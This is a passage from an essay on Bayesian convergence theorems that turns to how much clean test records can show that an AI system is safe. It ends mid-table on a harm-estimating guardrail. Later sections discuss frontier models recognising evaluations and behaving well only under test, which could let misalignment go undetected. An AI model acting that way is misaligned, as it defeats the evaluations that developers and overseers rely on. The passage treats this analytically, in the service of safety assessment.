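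The objection works against the mixture with U, because the person loses her modesty just when she starts to act on her conclusions. It does not apply to Quentin and his coin-tossing machine, because he never becomes certain of anything about the question. His modesty has a different drawback, since he learns nothing about the question, but that is reasonable if the question really is beyond him, as he believes.

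### Agreement, and exposing a false expert

Without countable additivity, opinions may also fail to merge. Suppose Petra is certain that Quentin's machine will toss the coin forever. Half of his prior is the same as hers, so any event he gives probability zero also has probability zero for her. If his prior were countably additive, she would be certain, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, that their opinions will merge. But his prior is not countably additive, and after every run of digits she gives "infinitely many ones" probability 1 while he gives it 1/2. The distance between their opinions stays at 1/2, although they agree exactly about any bounded stretch of the future.

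Elga denies that dropping countable additivity makes Bayesianism more vulnerable to the charge of excessive subjectivity. This example counts against him to some extent, because two people whose priors meet the usual condition fail to reach agreement without the axiom. But people whose countably additive priors don't meet the condition can also disagree forever, so the axiom was never a complete answer to the charge.

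Some merely finitely additive priors merge with every prior that is absolutely continuous with respect to them. Pomatto and colleagues prove that, for binary streams, such a prior merges in this way exactly when it is not a mixture of two different priors that give all finite runs the same probabilities. Quentin's prior is a mixture of this kind. An equivalent condition is that claims about finitely many digits can approximate any event as closely as one likes. The proof that a posterior reaches the truth relied on this property. Countable additivity guarantees it, but a prior can have it without being countably additive. For every countably additive prior, uncountably many priors that are not countably additive agree with it on all finite runs and still merge.

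Pomatto and colleagues connect this property with a practical problem. Bob claims to be an expert and announces a prior over data streams. Alice wants a test that an honest expert expects to pass with probability 0.95, say. But Bob may know nothing and choose his announcement at random to pass the test. Pomatto and colleagues consider only priors under which events can be divided into parts of any desired relative probability, as Savage's theory requires.

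If Bob may announce any such prior, finitely additive or not, then for every test of this kind he has a random strategy that passes with a probability as close to 0.95 as he likes, whatever the data. If he must announce a prior with the merging property, Alice can design a test that rejects him on a stream she picks in advance, such as endless zeros. For each prior he could announce, she finds a run of zeros long enough that the prior gives it a probability below 0.05, and she rejects him if that run occurs. Since Bob randomizes over finitely many priors, she will reject all of them after a long enough run of zeros.

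This test fails without the restriction because of priors like the lottery over first counterexamples. Such a prior can be certain that a 1 will appear and still give probability 1 to every finite run of zeros, so no number of observed zeros would count against someone who announced that prior.

When all priors are countably additive, Alice can use a test that an ignorant Bob fails on all but a meagre set of streams, whatever his strategy. Pomatto and colleagues show that no such test exists for the wider class of priors that merge. One prior in that class gives every meagre set probability zero, so an honest expert who held it would be certain to fail the test.

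## What happens when the hypotheses are about chances?

Alice's test rejects Bob after a run of zeros that his prior made improbable, although the run contradicts nothing he announced. Statisticians are usually in this position, because most of their hypotheses are about chances. A fair coin could land tails forever, and so could a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Each hypothesis is compatible with every data stream, so neither is a set of streams, and no method can identify the true one on every stream.

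Statisticians therefore ask for success with chance one. A method meets this standard if, whichever hypothesis is true, the method has chance one under that hypothesis of converging to it. For a coin of unknown bias, the observed proportion of heads is such a method, by the law of large numbers. The method still fails on some streams, but those streams have chance zero under the true hypothesis, regardless of the inquirer's prior. The learning theorists required success on every stream, whereas this standard requires success with chance one under every hypothesis.

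### Consistent priors

Statisticians call a prior consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior will, with chance one, concentrate around it. If a coin's bias is 0.6, for example, the posterior probability of the interval from 0.59 to 0.61 must approach 1, and so must that of every narrower interval around 0.6. A consistent prior is one that is consistent at every hypothesis under consideration.

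Doob's theorem gives a weaker guarantee. For independent observations with stable chances, it implies that a prior assigns probability zero to the set of hypotheses at which that prior is inconsistent. Belot points out that this set can be enormous. For example, someone who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is one in three has a prior that is consistent only at that hypothesis.

David Freedman explained in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that Doob's result is completely satisfactory if nature picks the true hypothesis by a random process whose probabilities are known, and the prior matches them. But if the truth is fixed and unknown, and a statistician picked her prior because it makes the calculations easy, she needs to know which hypotheses are the exceptions, and she would prefer a prior that has none.

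Freedman showed that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, a prior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in its support. A hypothesis is in the support if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. Suppose Quentin spreads his prior evenly over biases from 0.5 to 1. He will identify a bias of 0.7 or of exactly 0.5, even though he gives each single value probability zero, but he will never identify a bias of 0.3.

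*On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (Diaconis and Freedman 1990) proves a result that helps to explain this. If a prior gives at least some minimum probability to every reasonable region of hypotheses about a die, its posteriors concentrate near the observed proportions on every sequence of throws. Chance matters only in the next step, when the law of large numbers brings the observed proportions close to the true ones.

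### Infinitely many outcomes

Now suppose a machine prints positive integers, each independent of the others, and there is no largest integer that it can print. Two of the many possible hypotheses are these:

- Under the shallow law, 1 has a chance of 1/4, and each later number has three quarters of the chance of the number before it.
- Under the steep law, 1 has a chance of 3/4, and each later number has one quarter of the chance of the number before it.

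Freedman constructed a prior that has the shallow law in its support but, if the shallow law is true, converges to the steep law with chance one. More generally, if the true law gives infinitely many outcomes a positive chance, then for any false law there is a prior that has the true law in its support but converges to the false one.

An invented prior shows how this can happen. Petra gives the steep law a probability of about 0.99. She divides the rest among truncated versions of the shallow law, which allow only the numbers up to some k, with the chances scaled up to sum to one. The version with k = 1 gets 0.01, the version with k = 2 gets 0.0001, and each later version gets the square of the previous one's probability. The truncated versions get arbitrarily close to the shallow law as k grows, so the shallow law is in the support of her prior.

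Suppose the shallow law is true, and the first 20 numbers add up to 80, with 13 as the largest. The shallow law makes these data about 10¹⁹ times as probable as the steep law does. But the 13 rules out every truncated version with k below 13, and the remaining versions had a combined prior probability of only about 10⁻⁸¹⁹², so Petra is practically certain of the steep law. Each further number multiplies the shallow law's advantage by nine on average (averaging the logarithms), but larger numbers keep appearing and ruling out more truncated versions. In the long run, the combined prior probability of the remaining versions falls faster than this advantage grows, so the steep law remains more probable.

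Freedman traced such failures to prior assumptions about the tails. At any stage, the data give information about only finitely many outcomes, while the posterior covers all of them. What the prior implies about large numbers that have not yet appeared can therefore determine the result.

Freedman proved in 1965 that failure is typical, in the topological sense, and not confined to priors as peculiar as Petra's. Typical priors for this problem give positive probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis, yet they are consistent only at a meagre set of hypotheses. Anyone who doubts that topological size bears on belief can discount this theorem, as Huttegger did with Belot's. But no method could answer Belot's question about the stream on every stream, whereas here one can easily estimate each number's chance by its observed proportion, which converges to that chance with chance one,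 whichever law is true. By Kelly's standard, the inconsistent priors are therefore at fault.

### A cure and a relapse

Freedman showed how to build consistent priors for this problem. The simplest version works like breaking a stick of length one into pieces. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, and its length is the chance of a 1. The second is a random fraction of what is left, and its length is the chance of a 2, and so on. The fractions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

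This works because it turns one problem with infinitely many outcomes into a series of coin problems. The first fraction is the chance that a number is 1, the second is the chance that a number above 1 is 2, and so on. Since the fractions are independent, data about one don't affect the estimates of the others. If five of the first 20 numbers are ones, Petra's estimate for the first fraction is 6/22, or 0.27, the same as Laplace's rule gives for a coin. Her estimate of each fraction converges to the true value, so her estimate of the whole law does too.

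A Bayesian with definite opinions about the chances of some of the numbers can keep those opinions. She can specify her prior for the chances of the first thousand numbers almost as she likes and use stick-breaking for the rest. She can therefore use Freedman's method to approximate any prior by a consistent one.

Bayesians could also answer that Freedman had designed his bad priors to fail. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) summed up the reaction as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They replied with a prior that a practising statistician had proposed.

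Diaconis and Freedman consider the problem of estimating a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors are symmetric about zero but otherwise have an unknown distribution. The statistician S. R. Dalal had suggested a Dirichlet prior for that distribution, adjusted to make it symmetric. Dirichlet priors are a standard family, and for a machine that prints integers they are a form of stick-breaking and are consistent. Each is built around a base distribution, for which Diaconis and Freedman chose the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. For some error distributions, the resulting estimate is practically the same as if one were sure that the errors followed the Cauchy distribution.

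For example, suppose the true value is 0 and every error is either +2 or −2, with equal chances. A Cauchy density is proportional to 1/(1 + e²), where e is the error. If the value is 0, a reading of 2 and a reading of −2 together have a density proportional to 1/25. If the value is 1.73, the same pair has a density proportional to 1/16. After 50 such pairs, the likelihood of 1.73 is about five billion times that of the true value, and by symmetry so is the likelihood of −1.73.

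The estimate is whichever of these two values matches the sign that has turned up more often, since each extra reading of 2 multiplies the odds for 1.73 against −1.73 by about 14. The more frequent sign keeps changing, so the estimate swings between the two values forever. Diaconis and Freedman smoothed this two-valued example into an error distribution with three peaks, the highest at zero. With that distribution, the mean or median of the readings converges to the truth, but the Bayesian estimate does not.

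One objection was that a Dirichlet prior assigns probability 1 to error laws concentrated on countably many values, and so rules out the smooth law from the start. Diaconis and Freedman answered that the prior assigns positive probability to every neighbourhood of the smooth law and probability zero to every single law. If probability zero were enough to dismiss a law, a Bayesian could dismiss any troublesome law after the fact.

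### What secures consistency

Support is therefore not enough once there are infinitely many outcomes. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gave conditions that are. In plain terms, a prior is consistent at the true hypothesis if two things hold:

- The prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. (This is again an expected log likelihood ratio, now under the true chances.)
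- For any neighbourhood of the truth, some statistical test can tell the truth from all the hypotheses outside it, with chances of error that go to zero as data accumulate.

The likelihood of hypotheses at a small divergence from the truth falls only slowly relative to the truth's, while the test ensures that the likelihood of distant ones falls faster. Even if the nearby hypotheses start with very little probability, they eventually become more probable than the distant ones.

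Petra's prior over the two laws shows what goes wrong when no hypothesis is nearby in this sense. Each truncated law gives chance zero to numbers that the shallow law allows, so its divergence from the shallow law is infinite. The steep law's divergence is the logarithm of nine, or 2.2, and nothing in her prior is closer. The divergence between the three-peaked error law and everything the Dirichlet prior allows is also infinite. But Schwartz's conditions are sufficient, not necessary. The same Dirichlet prior is consistent when the density of the errors falls steadily on both sides of zero, even though the divergence is infinite there too.

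An example from Schwartz shows why the test matters even when there is only one unknown number, θ, which lies between 1 and 2. If θ is 1, the observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise they are spread evenly between 0 and 2/θ, so values of θ just below 2 produce almost the same data as θ = 1. If θ is 1 and the prior is uniform, the Bayesian estimate is 1.91 after 20 observations and approaches 2 as more are made. If the prior instead gives θ = 1 any positive probability, the estimate approaches 1.

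Many statisticians look for a prior that meets such conditions. Diaconis and Freedman also recommend making up data sets, calculating the posterior for each and revising the prior if the result looks unreasonable. This is a practical version of checking a prior stream by stream, which revealed the flaw in Petra's prior A.

Whether a Bayesian should choose her prior this way depends on what the prior is for. Diaconis and Freedman agree that someone who really has a sharp prior should use it, and that failure on hypotheses she gives probability zero is then "an irrelevant nuisance". But hardly anyone has such a prior in problems with many unknowns. People know a few rough facts and fill in the rest for convenience, and the details they fill in there can outweigh any amount of data.

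Subjective Bayesians also have reason to care about consistency, even if they think there are no true chances to discover. Diaconis and Freedman proved that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian is certain that her forecasts will converge with those from this prior, in a sense weaker than merging.

A small change in the prior can determine whether Bayesian estimates are consistent. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied how to predict a measurement on each person from an endless list of yes-or-no characteristics. Their prior gives weight to models in which only the first k characteristics matter, for infinitely many values of k. If the prior within each model is a standard normal distribution, the estimates are consistent whatever the true relationship, but if it is flat, they are usually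 inconsistent.

Consistency also doesn't make a posterior's margins of error trustworthy. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) concerns a relative of the Dirichlet prior that is consistent for every law on a countable set of outcomes. For some of these laws, the estimates have a bias that shrinks too slowly compared with the margins of error. In simulations, the share of intervals containing the truth could then be arbitrarily low.

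### When every hypothesis is false

All these results assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the prior gives weight to. Suppose Petra considers only two biases for a coin, 0.01 and 0.3, at even odds, and the true bias is 0.12. Each head multiplies her odds for 0.3 by 30, and each tail multiplies them by about 0.71. With 12 heads in every 100 tosses, the odds grow by an average of about 11% per toss. After 100 tosses they are about 30,000 to 1 in favor of 0.3.

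She becomes certain that the bias is 0.3, although 0.01 is numerically closer to the true bias of 0.12. Her posterior converges on the hypothesis with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and the divergence is 0.09 for a bias of 0.3 and 0.19 for a bias of 0.01. A hypothesis loses a lot of probability when something happens that it made almost impossible, and heads are 12 times as common as a bias of 0.01 implies. Her posterior looks just as it would if the bias really were 0.3, so to detect the error she would have to compare the observed 12% of heads with the 30% she now expects.

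Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. It settles if there is only one such hypothesis, but may never settle if several tie. Suppose Petra allows only biases of 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin is fair. Her odds for 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses that difference is typically about 100 in either direction, so her odds favor one bias by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Later the lead changes and she becomes equally certain of the other bias, which is also how the Cauchy example failed.

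A mixture of false hypotheses can also predict better than any one of them. When Petra gives her two hypotheses even odds, her forecast for the fair coin is exactly right, although both hypotheses are wrong. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found in 2017 that this can keep a posterior away from the best available hypothesis. In their simulations, a standard regression model assumed the same amount of noise in every observation, while the actual noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated and worse models, because a mixture of them fitted the data better than the best single model. To fix this, they propose raising the likelihood to a power below one, learned from the data, so that each observation counts for less.

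### Adding hypotheses along the way

A more natural response to a bad list of hypotheses is to extend it. Conditioning cannot add hypotheses, so Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded Bayesianism" that lets a person give some probability to a new hypothesis whenever somebody formulates one. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether such a person still converges to the truth once the true hypothesis is on her list.

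A Bayesian who adds new hypotheses as they are proposed still converges to the true chances if the new hypotheses eventually stop coming, because from then on she is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth on her list. If they never stop, she may not converge. The most permissive version of the proposal lets her give a new hypothesis any posterior probability she likes. Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and she already has this hypothesis. Somebody repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis that makes tails certain on the next toss, and each time she gives it a posterior of 0.2. Her probability for tails then keeps returning to at least 0.2 instead of approaching 0.1.

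Sterkenburg and de Heide show that she cannot prevent this just by setting aside a fixed amount of prior probability for hypotheses that nobody has yet formulated, and making every new hypothesis draw on it. People can still tailor new hypotheses to old data. Suppose the coin is fair, and after 100 tosses somebody proposes a hypothesis that makes all 100 results certain and gives the next toss a 0.9 probability of heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gave those results a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis gets almost all of the posterior probability.

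Another hundred or so tosses would discredit that hypothesis, but by then somebody can propose another. If each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the one before, waiting one extra toss makes up for the lower prior. Her forecasts can therefore be certain to keep missing the true chance, although she has had the true hypothesis all along.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data observed before it was added. The person treats the hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability that her own forecasts gave them. Its posterior when added then equals its prior, and since the total prior probability is limited, false hypotheses can do only limited harm. They prove that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, her forecasts for the next observation converge to the true chances with chance one, however many false hypotheses are added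 later. They only conjecture that her opinions about the whole future converge as well.

This means that her old evidence doesn't count towards the new hypothesis. Suppose Petra has watched 0, 1, 0, 1, … for 10,000 digits with her uniform prior and then thinks of the alternating pattern. If she gives it a prior of 0.01, its posterior is also 0.01, however well it fits the digits she has seen. But each further digit that fits the pattern roughly doubles its odds, so she favours it after seven more and gives it a probability of 0.99 after fourteen.

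The convergence result assumes a plan, fixed in advance, for how hypotheses would be proposed and what probabilities the learner would give them in response to every possible run of data. The data streams on which she fails have chance zero, but which streams these are depends on the plan. Sterkenburg and de Heide also leave open when she should look for new hypotheses, and their guarantee applies only after someone has proposed the true one.

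## What does credence that an AI system is safe guarantee?

Suppose Petra and Quentin have to assess whether an AI system will ever take a catastrophic action, such as helping someone release a pathogen. They watch it over successive episodes, recording a 1 for each episode in which it takes such an action and a 0 for each in which it doesn't. The hypothesis that it never will is then "always zero", and an assessor's credence in that hypothesis is the probability she assigns to it.

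If the episodes come from the stream that the claim is about, this credence has an unusually strong guarantee. It converges to the truth on every stream under any countably additive prior that gives "always zero" a positive probability, even if the episodes are not independent.

The drawback is that only a catastrophe can refute a mistaken belief that the system is safe, and the guarantee sets no deadline.

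Other guarantees need further assumptions. To learn how often an unsafe system fails, an assessor needs a consistent prior and independent episodes with a constant failure rate. Two assessors can be certain that they will come to agree only if their priors give probability zero to the same events.

### Two assessors with the same clean record

Petra and Quentin both give probability 1/2 to a failure rate of exactly zero. Petra spreads the other half uniformly over all rates from 0 to 1, while Quentin puts it all on a rate of one in a million. After n episodes without a failure, Petra's credence in a rate of zero is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and Quentin's is 1/(1 + 0.999999ⁿ).

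| Clean episodes | Petra's credence in rate zero | Quentin's credence in rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.50025 |
| 1 million | 0.999999 | 0.73 |
| 10 million | 0.9999999 | 0.99995 |

If the true failure rate is zero, both credences approach 1. But after 1,000 episodes, Petra is almost certain and Quentin has learned almost nothing. Petra thinks the chance of a failure in the next million episodes is only 0.1%, while Quentin thinks it is 32%.

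Petra's confidence comes mainly from her assumption that a system's failure rate, if it isn't zero, is probably high. A system with a high rate would have failed by now. But a system that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without a failure, and she would then be 99.9% sure that it never fails.

Suppose the rate really is one in 10,000. When the first failure comes, both assessors drop the hypothesis that the system never fails. Petra's estimate then approaches the true rate. After 100 failures in a million episodes, it is 0.000101. Quentin has only one hypothesis left, so he becomes certain that the rate is one in a million, and he stays certain however many failures he sees. Their opinions about the future therefore never merge. By Nielsen and Stewart's law, each gave merging a probability of only 1/2 at the start.

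### The limits of testing

Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear reactors have faced this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) discusses the requirement that a civil airliner's critical systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

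An assessor who starts with a flat prior over failure rates and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds to another t hours without one. To give even odds to a billion hours without a failure, she would need to have seen a billion already, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

An assessor with a stronger prior needs a shorter test, but most of her final confidence then comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a probability of 0.5 of surviving a million hours. To reach that figure, she had to give it a probability of 0.458 before the test.

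Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out would take another long run without failures.

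They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software being that reliable. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

### The worst prior that fits what an assessor believes

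Petra and Quentin agree about the probability of a zero rate, but few people could justify either of their opinions about the other rates. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor doesn't have to choose between them. She states only the beliefs she can defend, then uses whichever prior compatible with those beliefs gives the worst prediction.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers an assessor who states only a probability p that the software has no dangerous faults. Like Quentin's prior, the worst prior for predicting failure-free operation always puts p on a failure rate of zero and the rest on a single positive rate, q. If q were high, a few clean episodes would rule it out, and if it were very low, a failure would be unlikely anyway. The worst value is in between, and it depends on how long the clean record is and how far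 ahead the assessor wants to predict.

If the prior credence p that the system is safe is 1/2, then after a million clean episodes the probability of another clean million is lowest, at 0.828, when an unsafe system's failure rate q is about 0.9 in a million. Quentin's prior gives 0.830, close to this minimum, while Petra's gives 0.9999995. If p is 0.9, the minimum is 0.974.

With p = 1/2 and only 1,000 clean episodes, the probability that the next million are also clean can be as low as 0.502. A test this short may therefore add almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

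A prior that looks cautious but isn't is easy to choose. Before the first episode, Petra puts the chance of an immediate failure at 25% and Quentin puts it at one in two million. She starts out much more pessimistic than he does, but 1,000 episodes later she is much more optimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo warn about this effect and add that the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another.

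Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They ask how many miles without a fatality would justify 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. A standard statistical test that uses no prior requires 275 million miles.

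Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst prior puts 0.9 on exactly that level of safety and 0.1 on a rate barely worse than the human one. Her odds start at 9 to 1, and 69 million clean miles are enough to raise them to the required 19 to 1. If she is only 10% confident at first, her odds start at 1 to 9 and she needs 476 million clean miles.

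If she starts with only this belief, no number of clean miles can make her confident that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers. She never specified how probable that is, so the worst prior consistent with her belief gives it zero probability.

Assuming the worst prior instead of an ordinary one can greatly increase the testing an assessor needs, even when she states more of her beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider someone who wants a 99% chance that a safety system will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, she needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she keeps only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rates and assumes the worst within each range, she may need 46,861.

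The conservative method's conclusion holds for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, a guarantee that Petra's calculation lacks. But the conclusion still depends on those beliefs and on the assumed model of failures. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing p on experience with similar products made in the same way, but concede that nobody can be certain those products had no faults.

### Does a frontier model fit the assumptions?

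Safety engineers usually assume that the system stays the same, that its failures are independent, and that tests resemble real use. However, developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) keep changing them and releasing them into new settings.

Zhao and colleagues show that a small doubt about such a change can add millions of miles to the testing required. Suppose the 90%-confident assessor has her 69 million clean miles when the manufacturer updates the car. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no more miles. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million. If she is only 80% sure, she needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

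Independence is also doubtful when many copies of a model share a weakness, because a situation that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative conclusions.

A developer can run the same query on a frontier model many times, which is one advantage over aircraft. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to learn more from tests in which nothing went wrong. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers estimate this chance for every query in a small test set and fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale. They then extend the line to forecast the highest value among many more queries.

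For requests about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest value among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time.

This avoids part of Littlewood and Strigini's problem, because a record of near misses contains more information than a count of zero failures. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that a different mix of queries could cause failures that the tests missed.

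If a system's tests and its actual use involve different but known proportions of each type of demand, it may be possible to correct for the difference. Bishop and Povyakalo give a way to estimate a confidence bound in this case in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a harder problem, because it may respond differently to the same request in testing and in use.

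There is evidence that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz describes the predecessor as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it. This makes clean test results weaker evidence that either model would avoid catastrophic behavior outside a test, though it doesn't show that either would behave catastrophically.

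Suppose Petra moves 0.05 of her prior to the hypothesis that the system always behaves well in tests but not in real use. She keeps 0.5 on a rate of zero everywhere and spreads the remaining 0.45 uniformly over the other rates. After 1,000 clean tests, her credence that the system is safe everywhere is 0.908, and more clean tests can never raise it above 0.909.

Her credence in the dangerous hypothesis has meanwhile risen from 0.05 to 0.091. Both hypotheses predict clean tests, so the tests rule out their rivals but leave the odds between them at ten to one. These data cannot settle which of the two is true, just as in the case of the demon who hides a nonblack raven. To change the odds, she needs evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as observations of the system in real use.

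If the system recognizes only nine tests in ten, the one it misses still provides evidence. Petra then needs about 1,000 tests to learn what she would otherwise have learned from 100, provided she knows how often the system recognizes a test.

### What stands behind a rating of "low"?

Developers often state their conclusions in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The rating relies on the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026.

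One part of that argument concerns severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general and that Anthropic has not discovered. Anthropic calls this "very unlikely", and thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. If a reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, the chance of a catastrophe of this kind is at most 0.4%. If the reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% instead, the chance could be as high as 2%. Someone who would accept a 0.4% risk might well refuse a 2% risk.

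Anthropic gives four reasons for "very unlikely":

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that it designed to produce misaligned models
- the specific training that these models received
- its direct assessment of their alignment

Each of these reasons alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify more confidence, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

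Earlier models provide limited evidence even on favourable assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to a development method that has succeeded every time so far. After ten successes, the rule still gives the next attempt about an 8% chance of failing. Anthropic also can't be certain that its earlier models were successes in this sense, because it would not have discovered this kind of misalignment.

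A model that recognizes when it is being tested might pass the alignment assessment whatever its goals, and an earlier model might have done the same. This could weaken two of the reasons at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

So it's hard to say which formal guarantee could support a rating of "low". Convergence theorems apply to a prior and a stream of data, so a reader would need to know how much prior probability the assessors gave to the possibility that the model behaves well only in tests. Clean tests can't reduce that probability relative to the probability that the model is safe everywhere, so the rating has to rely on other evidence or on judgment to compare the two.

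Mowshowitz raises a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He tentatively agrees that the risk from a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is low, but he thinks Anthropic's marginal risk assessments ultimately rest on "vibes". For one of its biological thresholds, he asks what result would have counted as crossing it. Learning theorists would have the same objection, because they can't evaluate a method without knowing its verdicts.

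Agreement between assessors provides only limited assurance. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, which evaluates frontier models, questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Their agreement is useful evidence if METR relied on different data or assumptions. But if both organizations give too little probability to the same dangerous hypothesis, they could easily make the same mistake.

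Expressing confidence that an AI system is safe as a number is difficult. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case was meant to show that a model could not give much help to cyberattackers. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only 70% overall.

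They doubt that assessors can reach such high confidence about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components. Supporting a claim with several different arguments might help, because the claim would then not depend on any one of them. They still recommend estimating confidence because the attempt shows which doubts matter most and leads to better safety cases.

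### Deciding before the limit

None of this is a reason to do without credences. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, and that expert judgment will probably remain necessary. After a finite number of tests, a company has to decide whether to release a model, and refusing to decide delays whatever good the model would do.

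The learning theorist's simple rule doesn't help with this decision because it outputs "safe" until the first catastrophe, whether the system has completed one episode or ten million. A credence can at least depend on how many episodes have passed without a catastrophe, and people can weigh it against the possible harm.

Suppose a system is worth running for another million episodes only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. Petra would approve the run after about 100 clean episodes, and Quentin after about 4.1 million. Using credences doesn't settle whether to run the system, but it does show that they disagree about failure rates that are low but not zero.

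The two assessors may have little basis for their opinions about such rates. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts tend to estimate probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AI catastrophes.

Salako and Muhammad describe how an assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to decide whether to accept or reject a system. The assessor accepts the system only if the worst case is good enough. This makes sense when wrongly accepting a system would be much worse than wrongly rejecting one, but it can keep a safe system out of use for a long time.

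A developer can shorten the wait by releasing a system in stages. Suppose an assessor can defend a probability of 0.9 that the system's failure rate is zero. If the next stage is as long as the clean record so far, the worst-case chance of a failure during that stage is 2.6%. If the stage is a tenth as long as the record, the worst-case chance is 0.4%. Each clean stage then justifies a longer one. But the risks add up, and over an unlimited future the worst-case chance of a failure rises to 10%, which is the probability the assessor gave to a nonzero failure rate.

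*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar policy for self-driving cars, in which developers use conservative predictions to limit the risk early on. It also shows that records with too little detail can make an assessment dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, if a log shows that a safety monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, the assessor also needs to know how many were missed dangers and how many were false alarms.

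If the monitor stops an action, the assessor never sees what it would have led to. She has to reconstruct it, perhaps with a simulation, and any error in the simulation becomes an error in her data. This matters when developers block an AI system's suspicious actions, because those actions may be the best evidence of what the system would do without the safeguards.

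## Can an AI system's own Bayesian reasoning be guaranteed to keep it safe?

An AI system could do the Bayesian reasoning itself, estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and refusing the action if that chance is too high. Such a guardrail would evaluate one action at a time, whereas human assessors have to judge a whole system from its record. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask when the guardrail's estimates of harm would be high enough to rely on.

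### Using the more alarming theories

The guardrail starts with a finite or countable list of theories. Each theory gives probabilities for the data and for harm in any situation, and the guardrail updates a prior over the theories by conditioning. Suppose it is considering an action, and its theories now look like this:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.002 |
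| C | 0.09 | 0.2 |
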